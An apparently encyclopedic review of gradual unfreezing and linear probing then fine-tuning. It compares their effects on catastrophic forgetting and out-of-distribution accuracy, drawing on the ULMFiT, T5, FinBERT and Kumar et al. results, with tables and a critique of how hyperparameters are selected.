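# Gradual unfreezing and linear probing then fine-tuning: training schedules for generalisation under distribution shift

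## Fine-tuning, forgetting and distribution shift

Gradual unfreezing (GU) and linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) are two training schedules for adapting a pretrained neural network to a new task. Both start by training the last part of the network while the rest stays fixed. GU then unfreezes the remaining layers one at a time, from the output towards the input, while LP-FT unfreezes them all at once. GU was introduced in 2018 to keep a language model from forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. Researchers found in 2022 that LP-FT raised accuracy on images unlike those in the training set, and much of the interest in both schedules has since shifted to this benefit.

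### Adapting a pretrained network

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general dataset before giving it a particular job. A network that someone later adapts to a job has two parts. The backbone consists of the pretrained layers, which turn an input into a list of numbers called features. The head is a new output layer that turns the features into an answer for the task at hand. It is usually linear, and its weights usually start at random values, because pretraining never involved this task. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole predictor as

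f(x) = vᵀ g_B(x),

where B stands for the weights of the backbone, g_B(x) for the features of input x, and v for the head. In a ResNet-50, a common image network, the features are 2,048 numbers. A head for ten categories therefore has about 20,000 weights, against more than 20 million in the backbone.

Linear probing (LP) leaves the backbone at its pretrained weights B₀ and trains only v. It takes little compute, but it can only reweight existing features. Full fine-tuning (FT) also starts from B₀ but updates v and B together from the first step, so the features can adapt to the task. Starting from pretrained weights improves accuracy. Kumar and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 that reached 94% when trained from scratch and 98% after pretraining on unlabelled images, both on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes.

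Updating the backbone B can erase what the network learned earlier, because training on the new task optimises only for accuracy on that task. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting, a term that *FUN with Fisher* (Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2023) traces to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). One way to avoid this kind of forgetting is to insert adapters, which are small trainable modules, into a frozen backbone, so that the original weights cannot change.

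Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on the old task, which is different from poor accuracy on unfamiliar data in the new task. A network can forget its old task completely and still do well on the new one. Even if it keeps every old weight, it can fail when the inputs of the new task change.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on fresh test examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test examples from a different source. In symbols, training examples come from a distribution P_id, and we compare the average loss of the same predictor f over P_id and over a different distribution P_ood. The gap can be large. One CIFAR-10 network scores 98% on CIFAR-10 but 82% on STL, another collection of photographs that shares most of CIFAR-10's categories.

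The shifts that matter most here are covariate shifts, in which the input distribution changes, so that P_id(x) and P_ood(x) differ, but the rule that assigns labels to inputs, P(y | x), stays the same. In *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu and Gurevych (2024) count noisy images, new visual domains and new languages as covariate shifts.

Satellite photographs make a good example. Kumar and colleagues used a dataset in which a network must sort images into 62 categories of land use, such as "hospital". They fine-tuned on photographs of North America and tested on Africa and Europe. A hospital is a hospital on any continent, but roofs, roads and vegetation look different from above. Full fine-tuning reached 56.5% on new North American images and 32.0% on the African and European ones. (The label rule is probably not perfectly constant.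 Another of the categories is "impoverished settlement", and it would be surprising if annotators drew that line in exactly the same place everywhere.)

The usual example of distribution shift in text is a change of language. Liu and colleagues trained multilingual models on about 87,600 English question-answering examples and tested them on questions in other languages. With ordinary adapter training, the model XLM-R scored 83.5 in English, on a 0–100 measure of word overlap with the correct answer. It averaged 70.1 across ten other languages, with a low of 65.5 in Arabic. An older model, mBERT, did as well in English but scored 34.5 in Thai.

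Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, is built so that the relation between image and label changes from one domain to the next. A network that learns the training relation perfectly will therefore make errors in a new domain. Liu and Gurevych set such spurious correlations aside as a separate problem, and results on covariate shift should be tested before they are applied to it.

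### One procedure for both schedules

Liu and colleagues describe GU and LP-FT as special cases of a single algorithm. It keeps a set S of trainable parts. At the start S contains only the head. Training then runs as follows, for a network of L layers and an unfreezing interval of k steps:

1. Draw a batch of training data.
2. If the step number is a multiple of k (zero included) and no greater than kL, call a selection rule, which returns some layers or none, and add those layers to S.
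3. Run the batch through the whole network.
4. Update the weights of whatever is in S.

Once a layer joins S, it stays there. A frozen layer still takes part in step 3 and shapes the features, but it does not change. If the backbone stays frozen throughout and only adapters are trained, "layer" in this procedure means that layer's adapter.

The schedules differ only in their selection rule. For GU, the rule returns the highest layer that is still frozen. For LP-FT, it returns nothing for the first k steps and then every layer. The two older methods can be described the same way. For full fine-tuning, the rule returns every layer at step 0, and for linear probing it always returns nothing.

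In a network of 12 layers, numbered 11 at the top to 0 at the bottom, gradual unfreezing (GU) with k = 100 trains the head and layer 11 from step 0, adds layer 10 at step 100, and continues down to layer 0 at step 1,100. Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) with k = 1,000 trains only the head for the first 1,000 steps, then trains all 12 layers with it.

| Step | Layers training under GU (k = 100) | Layers training under LP-FT (k = 1,000) |
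|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | 6 | 0 |
| 999 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 12 |
| 1,100 | 12 | 12 |

With these settings, the bottom layer stays frozen for about the same time under both schedules. The schedules differ in the upper layers. By step 1,000, the top layer has had 1,000 updates under GU and none under LP-FT. So, at least in this version, GU never trains the head alone on the original features.

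Gradual unfreezing with the same unfreezing interval k can include a short probing stage in one paper but not in another. Liu and Gurevych count steps from 1, so only the head trains until step k, when the top block joins. With 12 blocks and k = 100, the bottom block joins at step 1,200. Papers also differ on LP-FT. In most of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues fit the head to the frozen features by logistic regression and start fine-tuning from the result, so the probing stage has no step count.

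### Choosing settings on ID data only

Each of these methods requires a learning rate, a stopping point and a value of k. The standard way to choose them is to hold back part of the data as a validation set, try several values and keep those that perform best on it. When the goal is OOD accuracy, one must also decide which data to hold back.

Kumar and colleagues swept over six learning rates on most of their datasets and stopped training early according to ID validation accuracy. They used OOD data only for the final evaluation, because OOD accuracy is meant to estimate performance on data that was unavailable during training. A researcher who tunes on the African photographs measures how well the method does when labelled African photographs are available, and in that case it would make more sense to train on them.

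Choosing settings on the test domain raises accuracy enough to distort comparisons between methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares nine training algorithms on seven image datasets, with settings selected in three ways. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% OOD accuracy with a validation set from the training domains and 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation, which holds back a whole training domain at a time. It averaged 68.9% with a validation set from the test domain, the "oracle" method, even though the oracle was limited to 20 evaluations per algorithm and early stopping was forbidden. Under each criterion, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than about one point. The oracle's gain of about two points over training-domain validation is therefore larger than any advantage the specialised algorithms showed, and a method tuned on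 the test domain will tend to beat a baseline that was not. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark. Kumar and colleagues measured a gain of the same size when they broke their own rule against such selection as an experiment. The accuracy of full fine-tuning, averaged over ten OOD test sets, rose from 59.3% to 61.3%.

The same caution applies to results reported for the schedules. Liu and Gurevych plot the gain from GU against k and report the "maximum possible" OOD improvement, which is the highest point on the OOD curve. A practitioner with only ID data cannot be sure of choosing the k that achieves it.

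Tuning on ID data may select the wrong settings. Liu and colleagues note that trends in English can disagree with trends in other languages. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps ID validation to prevent leakage but acknowledges that it may not be the best guide. The resulting loss in OOD performance seems to vary a lot. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted an image model to outline lesions and tested it on images from other institutions. In five of six searches, the setting chosen on ID data was not the best on at least one of these external test sets, but the losses were small. In the search over learning rates for colonoscopy images, the chosen rate trailed the best by at most 0.009 on any single external set, on an overlap score from 0 to 1, and had the highest average over all three (0.757, against 0.744 for the runner-up).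 By contrast, in *Baszta* (2026), a report on a safety classifier for Polish text, choosing by ID score would have selected the system that did worst on OOD data.

### Effective robustness

This variation arises partly because ID and OOD accuracy often rise together, but not on every shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted one against the other for thousands of models in *Accuracy on the Line*. On rescaled axes, the points for many shifts fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 162 models on a satellite-image task, with later years and a worst-region score as the OOD test, the fit had an R² of 0.984. Changing hyperparameters, training longer or adding more ID data moved a model along the line. When this pattern holds, the model with the best ID accuracy also has the best OOD accuracy, or close to it, so selecting on ID accuracy alone works well. The pattern did not hold on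 Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, where models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital.

The line also supplies a baseline. A method that raises OOD accuracy only by raising accuracy in general has done something useful, but it has not made the model any more robust than its ID score would lead one to expect. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as the part that is left over:

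ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_id(f)).

Here β is the trend fitted to ordinary models, so β(acc_id(f)) is the OOD accuracy one would predict from the ID accuracy alone. In their example of why this matters, model A has 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy, and model B has 90% and 76%. B has higher OOD accuracy, but if the trend predicts 72% for A and 84% for B (invented figures), A has an effective robustness of +3 points and B of −8.

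A positive ρ is not enough to recommend a method, because a method can lower both accuracies and still end up above the line. Taori and colleagues found this in networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to pixels. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, the networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet for ResNet-50 models this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. They therefore pair ρ with relative robustness, the difference in OOD accuracy with and without the intervention. The changes that Liu and Gurevych report for GU against standard training are equivalent to relative robustness.

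Measuring effective robustness also requires a usable trend line between ID and OOD accuracy. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) describes a set of blood-cell models whose ID accuracies all lie between 0.98 and 0.997. With almost no spread in ID accuracy, the slope means little, and ranking the models by ρ gives the same order as ranking them by OOD accuracy. The usual definition, which *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls "single-ID", measures ID accuracy on one test set, but backbones with different pretraining data may not share a trend. Miller and colleagues saw this with wildlife photographs, where models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

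In a training schedule, k is hard to choose. Miller and colleagues' result suggests that ID validation is a reasonable way to pick a learning rate, at least on shifts where ID and OOD accuracy have a close linear relationship. But a schedule is worth using only if it raises OOD accuracy above what that relationship predicts, and ID accuracy doesn't measure that gain. When Kumar and colleagues compared methods, full fine-tuning beat linear probing by about 2 points on ID data but lost to it by about 7 on OOD data, so choosing by ID accuracy alone would have picked the worse method for OOD data.

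## Gradual unfreezing as a remedy for forgetting

By 2018, image researchers routinely started from pretrained networks, while most text classifiers still learned nearly all of their weights from scratch. Earlier attempts to fine-tune language models, which are trained to predict the next word of a text, had needed millions of documents from the target domain to work well. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) argued that the problem was the training methods, which led language models to overfit small datasets and suffer catastrophic forgetting when fine-tuned with a classifier. Their method, ULMFiT, introduced gradual unfreezing (GU) as one of three techniques meant to prevent this.

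### The three stages of ULMFiT

The backbone of ULMFiT is a language model with three LSTM layers. (An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward.) Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the next word on WikiText-103, a set of 28,595 Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. This stage is the most expensive, but it has to happen only once.
2. The model continues next-word training on the text of the target task, such as film reviews, without using the labels. All layers train from the start.
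3. A new head replaces the word-predicting output, and the network trains on the labelled examples. The head has two linear blocks, and its weights are the only ones that start from random values.

Gradual unfreezing belongs to the third stage, which Howard and Ruder considered the most critical. Fine-tuning too aggressively erases what the language model learned, while fine-tuning too cautiously makes the model converge slowly and overfit.

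Gradual unfreezing starts from the last layer because that layer holds the least general knowledge. This idea comes from Yosinski and colleagues (2014), who found that features in image networks change from general to task-specific between the first layer and the last. Each epoch (one pass through the training data) unfreezes one more layer, and once every layer is unfrozen, all of them train together until convergence. The lowest layers, which hold the most general knowledge about language, therefore change last and for the shortest time.

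The unfreezing interval k is thus one epoch, whatever the size of the dataset. Liu and Gurevych use a fixed number of steps, which is a later modification. The six datasets in the ULMFiT experiments range from 5,500 to 650,000 training examples, so the lower layers stayed frozen for over a hundred times as many examples on the largest dataset as on the smallest.

### Layer-wise and slanted triangular learning rates

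The second technique gives each layer its own learning rate. Howard and Ruder call it discriminative fine-tuning. If η_l is the learning rate of layer l, the rule is

η_(l−1) = η_l / 2.6.

They chose the last layer's learning rate by training that layer alone, then divided the rate by 2.6 for each layer below it. If the last layer's rate is 0.01, the next four layers get about 0.0038, 0.0015, 0.0006 and 0.0002. As with unfreezing, the reasoning is that layers holding general knowledge should change less. Gradual unfreezing amounts to a layer-wise learning rate that is zero until the layer is unfrozen.

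Some of the benefit of the 2.6 rule may come from lowering the average learning rate. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) applied the rule unchanged to six image architectures and compared it with a uniform rate. The rule did better on two of the six when the base rate was 0.01 and on five when it was 0.1. A moderate rate cut would be expected to produce this pattern, because it helps most when the starting rate is too high.

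The third technique, the slanted triangular learning rate, changes the rate over time. The rate rises quickly, so that the weights soon reach a suitable region, and then falls slowly while training refines them. For step t out of T,

cut = ⌊T · cut_frac⌋

p = t / cut, if t < cut

p = 1 − (t − cut) / (cut · (1/cut_frac − 1)), otherwise

η_t = η_max · (1 + p · (ratio − 1)) / ratio.

Here cut_frac is the share of training spent increasing the rate, p rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and ratio is the highest rate divided by the lowest. The usual settings were cut_frac = 0.1, ratio = 32 and η_max = 0.01. With these settings, over 1,000 steps, the rate starts at about 0.0003, peaks at 0.01 at step 100, falls to about 0.005 by step 550 and returns to its starting value at the end.

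### Chain-thaw, an earlier layer-by-layer schedule

Chain-thaw, a close predecessor of gradual unfreezing, was used in *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations* (Felbo, Mislove and colleagues, 2017). They pretrained an LSTM on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which emoji had appeared in each, then adapted it to detect emotion, sentiment and sarcasm. Chain-thaw first trains the new layers until validation accuracy stops improving. It then trains each layer on its own, starting from the layer nearest the input, and finally trains the whole network together. After each phase it reloads the best weights found so far.

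Unlike gradual unfreezing, chain-thaw freezes each layer again after its turn, so layers do not adapt to one another until the final phase. It also works upwards from the input once the new layers have trained. The general procedure in the previous section does not cover chain-thaw, because layers in that procedure stay unfrozen once released.

Chain-thaw matched or beat the alternatives on all eight small datasets, which had between 250 and about 7,200 training examples each. Training only the last layer gave most of the same advantage. It beat full fine-tuning (FT) on every dataset, by 0.02 to 0.14 on scores from 0 to 1, and chain-thaw never added more than 0.01 to that. The pretrained features probably suited these tasks so well because predicting an emoji is close to judging sentiment. Training only the last layer worked much less well for ULMFiT, whose features came from predicting words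 in Wikipedia.

### The ULMFiT ablation

An ablation removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. Howard and Ruder ran their ablations on IMDb (25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative), TREC-6 (5,500 questions of six types) and AG (120,000 news articles on four topics). They held back 10% of each training set and measured the percentage of those examples that each method misclassified. Every method except the full combination used early stopping.

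| Third-stage training | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| Full fine-tuning (FT) | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| FT + layer-wise rates | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Chain-thaw | 5.39 | 6.71 | 5.90 |
| GU | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| GU + layer-wise rates | 5.39 | 5.86 | 6.04 |
| GU + slanted triangular rate | 5.04 | 6.02 | 5.35 |
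| GU + cosine annealing | 5.70 | 6.38 | 5.29 |
| GU + layer-wise + slanted triangular (ULMFiT) | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Combining all three techniques gave the lowest error on IMDb and TREC-6 and close to the lowest on AG. Gradual unfreezing alone helped much less. It lowered the IMDb error by half a percentage point, or about a dozen of the 2,500 held-out reviews, and matched full fine-tuning to two decimal places on TREC-6 and AG. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that each technique is beneficial on its own.

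One other pair of rows isolates the effect of unfreezing. With layer-wise rates already in use, adding gradual unfreezing lowered the error from 5.57% to 5.39% on IMDb and from 6.21% to 5.86% on TREC-6, but raised it from 5.62% to 6.04% on AG. The TREC-6 difference is only about two questions, since each of the roughly 550 held-out questions accounts for about 0.18 points.

Adding the slanted triangular rate to gradual unfreezing lowered the error on all three datasets, from 6.37 to 5.04 on IMDb, from 6.86 to 6.02 on TREC-6 and from 5.81 to 5.35 on AG. The schedule might have done as well without any unfreezing. The table can't rule this out because it has no row for full fine-tuning with the slanted triangular rate, with or without layer-wise rates. The ablation of the second stage, in which nothing is frozen, suggests that the schedule can help without gradual unfreezing. Adding it to layer-wise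 rates there lowered the error from 5.55 to 5.00 on IMDb and from 6.36 to 5.69 on TREC-6.

The last layer's learning rate was 0.01 in the layer-wise rows, but plain full fine-tuning and plain unfreezing used 0.001 throughout. This tenfold difference in the top rate may also explain some of the difference between those rows.

The ablation is good evidence for ULMFiT as a package but weak evidence for gradual unfreezing, which produced one modest gain when tested alone. *MultiFiT* (Eisenschlos et al., 2019), a multilingual successor that Howard and Ruder co-authored, kept the layer-wise rates but replaced both gradual unfreezing and the slanted triangular rate. It reported better results with label smoothing and a one-cycle schedule with a cosine shape.

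Chronopoulou, Baziotis and Potamianos (2019) ran an independent experiment on LSTMs in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Transfer Learning from Pretrained Language Models*. They pretrained on 20 million tweets, then unfroze the new layers first, the pretrained hidden layers second and the word embeddings last. They tested this schedule with and without an auxiliary loss, which makes the network keep predicting words while it learns to classify. The scores are F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall, here from 0 to 100), averaged over five runs.

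| Dataset | No auxiliary loss | + unfreezing | Auxiliary loss | + unfreezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony18 | 42.7 | 41.8 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Sent17 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 |
| SCv2 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| SCv1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| PsychExp | 38.3 | 38.7 | 40.9 | 45.8 |

Without the auxiliary loss, unfreezing changed the score by less than a point in either direction, which is within the spread between runs on most of the datasets. With the auxiliary loss, unfreezing raised the score on all five, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Here, too, unfreezing did little alone and more in combination, and this time the design can show it because each condition can be compared with its counterpart. The auxiliary loss protects the old skill directly, since the network keeps training on it, and it raised the score more than unfreezing did on every dataset except PsychExp.

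### From LSTMs to Transformers

Soon after ULMFiT, the Transformer replaced the LSTM as the standard network for text. Transformers process all the words in parallel and have many more layers, typically 12 or 24. *FinBERT* (Araci, 2019) applied all three ULMFiT techniques to BERT, a 12-layer Transformer language model, to classify sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral.

Araci multiplied the learning rate by 0.85 per layer instead of dividing it by 2.6, so BERT's bottom layer trained at about a sixth of the top layer's rate. Dividing by 2.6 would have given the bottom layer less than one thirty-thousandth of the top rate, which is as good as freezing it. Araci also unfroze the layers faster. Training began with the head alone, and another layer joined after each third of an epoch, or roughly every 16 steps, so the lowest of the 12 layers joined after four of the six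 epochs.

| Techniques | Loss | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Slanted triangular rate | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Slanted triangular + GU | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Slanted triangular + layer-wise rates | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Araci concluded that gradual unfreezing was the most important of the three. The second and third rows support this by comparing the same slanted triangular rate with and without unfreezing, a comparison missing from the ULMFiT ablation. Accuracy was five points higher with unfreezing, but the loss was unchanged, and the gain in accuracy over using none of the techniques was three points. The results also come from one dataset of 4,845 sentences, and no row has unfreezing alone. Still, this is the clearest result in favour of the schedule from these early studies.

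A much larger test had the opposite result. Raffel and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, compared fine-tuning methods on T5, a Transformer with 12 encoder layers that read the input and 12 decoder layers that write the output. They divided the 2¹⁸ (262,144) fine-tuning steps into 12 episodes of about 21,845 steps and unfroze one more encoder layer and one more decoder layer in each, starting from the top. They used a fixed number of steps instead of ULMFiT's one epoch per layer because their datasets varied so much in size.

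| Benchmark | All parameters from the start | GU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (language understanding) | 83.28 | 82.50 | −0.78 |
| SuperGLUE (harder language understanding) | 71.36 | 70.79 | −0.57 |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 80.88 | 79.17 | −1.71 |
| CNN/DM (summarisation) | 19.24 | 18.95 | −0.29 |
| English to German | 26.98 | 26.71 | −0.27 |
| English to French | 39.82 | 39.02 | −0.80 |
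| English to Romanian | 27.65 | 26.93 | −0.72 |

In Raffel and colleagues' T5 experiments, gradual unfreezing did slightly worse than fine-tuning all parameters from the start on all seven benchmarks. They called the loss minor, noted some speedup in training, and suggested that a more carefully tuned schedule might do better. Later researchers proposed that this schedule had kept the layers frozen for too long.

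T5 is also an unusual test case. It answers every task by generating text, so it needs no new head. Chronopoulou and colleagues justify protecting the backbone early in training by arguing that gradients from randomly initialised layers add noise to the pretrained ones, but T5 has no such layers. T5 also uses the same weights for its output layer and its input embeddings, so the embeddings, which ULMFiT would unfreeze last, trained from the first step.

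In smaller experiments on Transformers, gradual unfreezing also mostly did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Uria Rodriguez, Jafari and Ormerod (2019), in *Language models and Automated Essay Scoring*, trained BERT and a similar model, XLNet, to score school essays on eight assignments, unfreezing one layer per epoch as in ULMFiT. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced mean agreement with the human grades by 5.80% for BERT and 2.35% for XLNet. Layer-wise learning rates reduced it less (by 1.85% and 0.08%), and both models still did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning when the two methods were combined. Gradual unfreezing beat ordinary fine-tuning on only one of the eight assignments for each model, and by only 0.04% for BERT.

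Yang and Ma (2022), in *Improving Stability of Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models via Component-Wise Gradient Norm Clipping*, investigated why gradual unfreezing can fail. They fine-tuned the 24-layer version of BERT on RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. They trained for three epochs before each unfreezing step, which they judged long enough for the unfrozen layers to converge. Accuracy was significantly worse than with full fine-tuning. Once lower layers were unfrozen, the weights barely changed, including those of the newly unfrozen layers. They suspected that the upper layers had converged to a solution that depended on the frozen layers below and could no longer adapt when those layers became trainable.

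To test this explanation, they reset the upper layers to their pretrained weights each time they unfroze more layers. Accuracy was consistently much higher than with ordinary gradual unfreezing, but it varied more between runs and peaked only once nearly all layers were training. This supports their explanation, at least for schedules that let each group of layers converge. FinBERT trains for only 16 steps between unfreezings, which leaves little time for convergence and may partly explain why Araci's result was so different.

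### Rising validation error as a sign of forgetting

These comparisons measure accuracy on the new task, but gradual unfreezing was originally meant to prevent forgetting. The early papers infer forgetting from how validation error or loss changes during training. Howard and Ruder found that under full fine-tuning, their classifier's validation error reached its lowest point early, after the first epoch on IMDb, and then rose, whereas under ULMFiT it stayed level or kept improving until late in training. They interpreted the rise as overfitting together with a loss of pretrained knowledge. Araci saw the same pattern in FinBERT's validation loss, which was lowest after the first epoch without the three techniques and far more stable with all three.

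Rising validation error shows overfitting, but not necessarily forgetting, because the curve would look the same if the network had kept all of its language knowledge and memorised the training labels. Neither paper tested the fine-tuned model on next-word prediction, which would have distinguished forgetting from memorisation. The curves also compare using all three techniques with using none, so they do not isolate the effect of unfreezing. Howard and Ruder credit the stability to the learning-rate schedule. Early stopping selects the model from the best epoch, so the later rise in error matters little in practice. The 6.87% error for full fine-tuning on IMDb was already obtained with early stopping.

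Yang and Ma came closer to a direct measurement by comparing the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones. Gradual unfreezing changed the weights less than full fine-tuning, as its inventors intended, but it gave worse accuracy on RTE. Keeping the pretrained weights nearly intact is therefore not enough to improve accuracy on the new task.

Measuring forgetting in the strict sense requires retesting the model on the old task. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT on four tasks in turn and measured how far accuracy on each earlier task had fallen by the end. With full fine-tuning, it fell by 19.9 percentage points on average. Pandey then froze different shares of the network and found that forgetting dropped sharply only when more than about 95% of the weights were frozen. Models with 86.5% or 93%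 frozen behaved much more like fully fine-tuned ones. This is discouraging for gradual unfreezing, which ends with all the weights unfrozen.

For gradual unfreezing itself, Pandey measures forgetting less directly, by how similar the internal representations of different tasks remained in GPT-2, another Transformer language model. A similarity of 1 means that the tasks' average representations point in the same direction. Similarity was 0.9982 when only the head was trained, 0.9943 and 0.9911 under two progressively broader unfreezing schedules, and 0.8542 under full fine-tuning. The schedules thus kept most of the shared structure, but lost more of it as they unfroze more layers. The size of the gap to full fine-tuning remains unclear, because other GPT-2 runs in the same paper gave full fine-tuning similarities of 0.8935 and 0.9897.

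### Tests on familiar data

All of the accuracy tests above were in-distribution (ID), although several of these papers discuss a change of domain. ULMFiT has a second stage because film reviews are written differently from Wikipedia. Chronopoulou and colleagues found that unfreezing helped most on tasks far from Twitter, the source of their pretraining data. In both cases the domain changes between pretraining and fine-tuning, so the model is trained on labelled examples from the new domain before testing.

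Gradual unfreezing did no better on images under the same conditions. *Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos* (2025) compared many fine-tuning strategies on a ResNet-50, and unfreezing from the top layers downwards outperformed only training the classifier layer alone. In their tests across languages, Liu and colleagues addressed the separate question of whether gradual unfreezing helps under distribution shift.

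## Linear probing then fine-tuning: the procedure and the image results

Kumar and colleagues studied distribution shift in images a year before Liu and colleagues tested training schedules across languages. They used linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), the simpler of the two schedules, which practitioners already knew as a rule of thumb. Levine and colleagues (2016) used it to train robots to turn camera images into motor commands, Kanavati and Tsuneki (2021) used it in transfer learning for medical images, and a beginners' tutorial for the deep-learning library fastai included it. According to Kumar and colleagues, nobody had used it to raise out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

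### The two stages

The first stage is linear probing. With the backbone frozen, each training image x_i always produces the same features g_B₀(x_i), so finding the head is an ordinary logistic regression:

v_lp = argmin_v Σ_i −log p(y_i | v, g_B₀(x_i)) + λ‖v‖².

Here p(y_i | v, g_B₀(x_i)) is the probability the head assigns to the correct label, and the last term is an L2 penalty that keeps the head's weights small. Kumar and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one with the best in-distribution (ID) validation accuracy.

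The second stage is full fine-tuning (FT) starting from v_lp, for 20 epochs on most datasets and 50 on the two smallest. The learning rate with the best ID validation accuracy tended to be lower for this stage than for ordinary fine-tuning. The whole procedure takes about as much compute as fine-tuning alone, because fitting a head to fixed features takes little.

On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, Kumar and colleagues trained the head by gradient descent. Both methods ran for 10 epochs, which LP-FT split equally between probing and fine-tuning. They tried learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 for full fine-tuning, but 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001 for the second stage of LP-FT. The ranges overlap only at 0.0001, so the ImageNet comparison mixes the effect of probing the head first with that of fine-tuning at lower learning rates. Kumar and colleagues report that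 the comparisons were not particularly sensitive to the learning rate.

### Six training sets and ten OOD test sets

Each experiment adapted a backbone to one training set and tested it on new images from the same source and on images from at least one other source.

| Training data (ID) | OOD test data | Backbone and pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL; CIFAR-10.1, a close replica of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 on unlabelled ImageNet |
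| Living-17 (17 kinds of animal) | Other subtypes, such as polar bears after training on black bears | Same |
| Entity-30 (30 categories such as "fruit") | Other subtypes | Same |
| DomainNet sketches (40 categories) | Photographs, clip art and paintings | ResNet-50, CLIP |
| Satellite images of North America (FMoW) | Africa and Europe | ResNet-50, MoCo-TP on unlabelled satellite images |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch | ViT-B/16, CLIP |

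MoCo trains a network without labels by teaching it to recognise two altered versions of the same picture as a match. CLIP trains a network to match pictures from the web with their captions. ViT-B/16 is a Transformer for images and was the largest publicly available CLIP model. The four ImageNet variants are ImageNetV2, a new collection made in nearly the same way as ImageNet; ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions; ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches; and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

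Kumar and colleagues chose each backbone so that its pretraining had covered images like those in the test, so their results apply to well-matched backbones. They expected a backbone pretrained on ImageNet to have poor features for satellite images or sketches, in which case full fine-tuning might do better than linear probing (LP).

### ID and OOD accuracy

Each cell below gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy, in percent. The results are averages over three runs, except on ImageNet, where there was one run per setting.

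| Dataset | FT | LP | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 97.3 / 82.4 | 91.8 / 85.1 | 97.5 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.6 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
| FMoW | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
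| ImageNet, mean of four OOD sets | 81.7 / 48.1 | 79.7 / 58.1 | 81.7 / about 60.5 |
| Average (6 ID sets, 10 OOD sets) | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

LP-FT had the highest average on both ID and OOD data. It beat full fine-tuning by 0.6 points ID and 9.6 points OOD, and linear probing by almost 3 points on each.

The largest gain was on DomainNet. A network fully fine-tuned on sketches recognised 55.3% of photographs, whereas linear probing reached 87.2% and LP-FT 86.8%. On paintings the figures were 50.3%, 74.5% and 75.9%. DomainNet was also the only dataset where linear probing beat full fine-tuning on new images from the training distribution, in this case sketches. Kumar and colleagues suggest that its training set of about 20,000 images may be too small for full fine-tuning.

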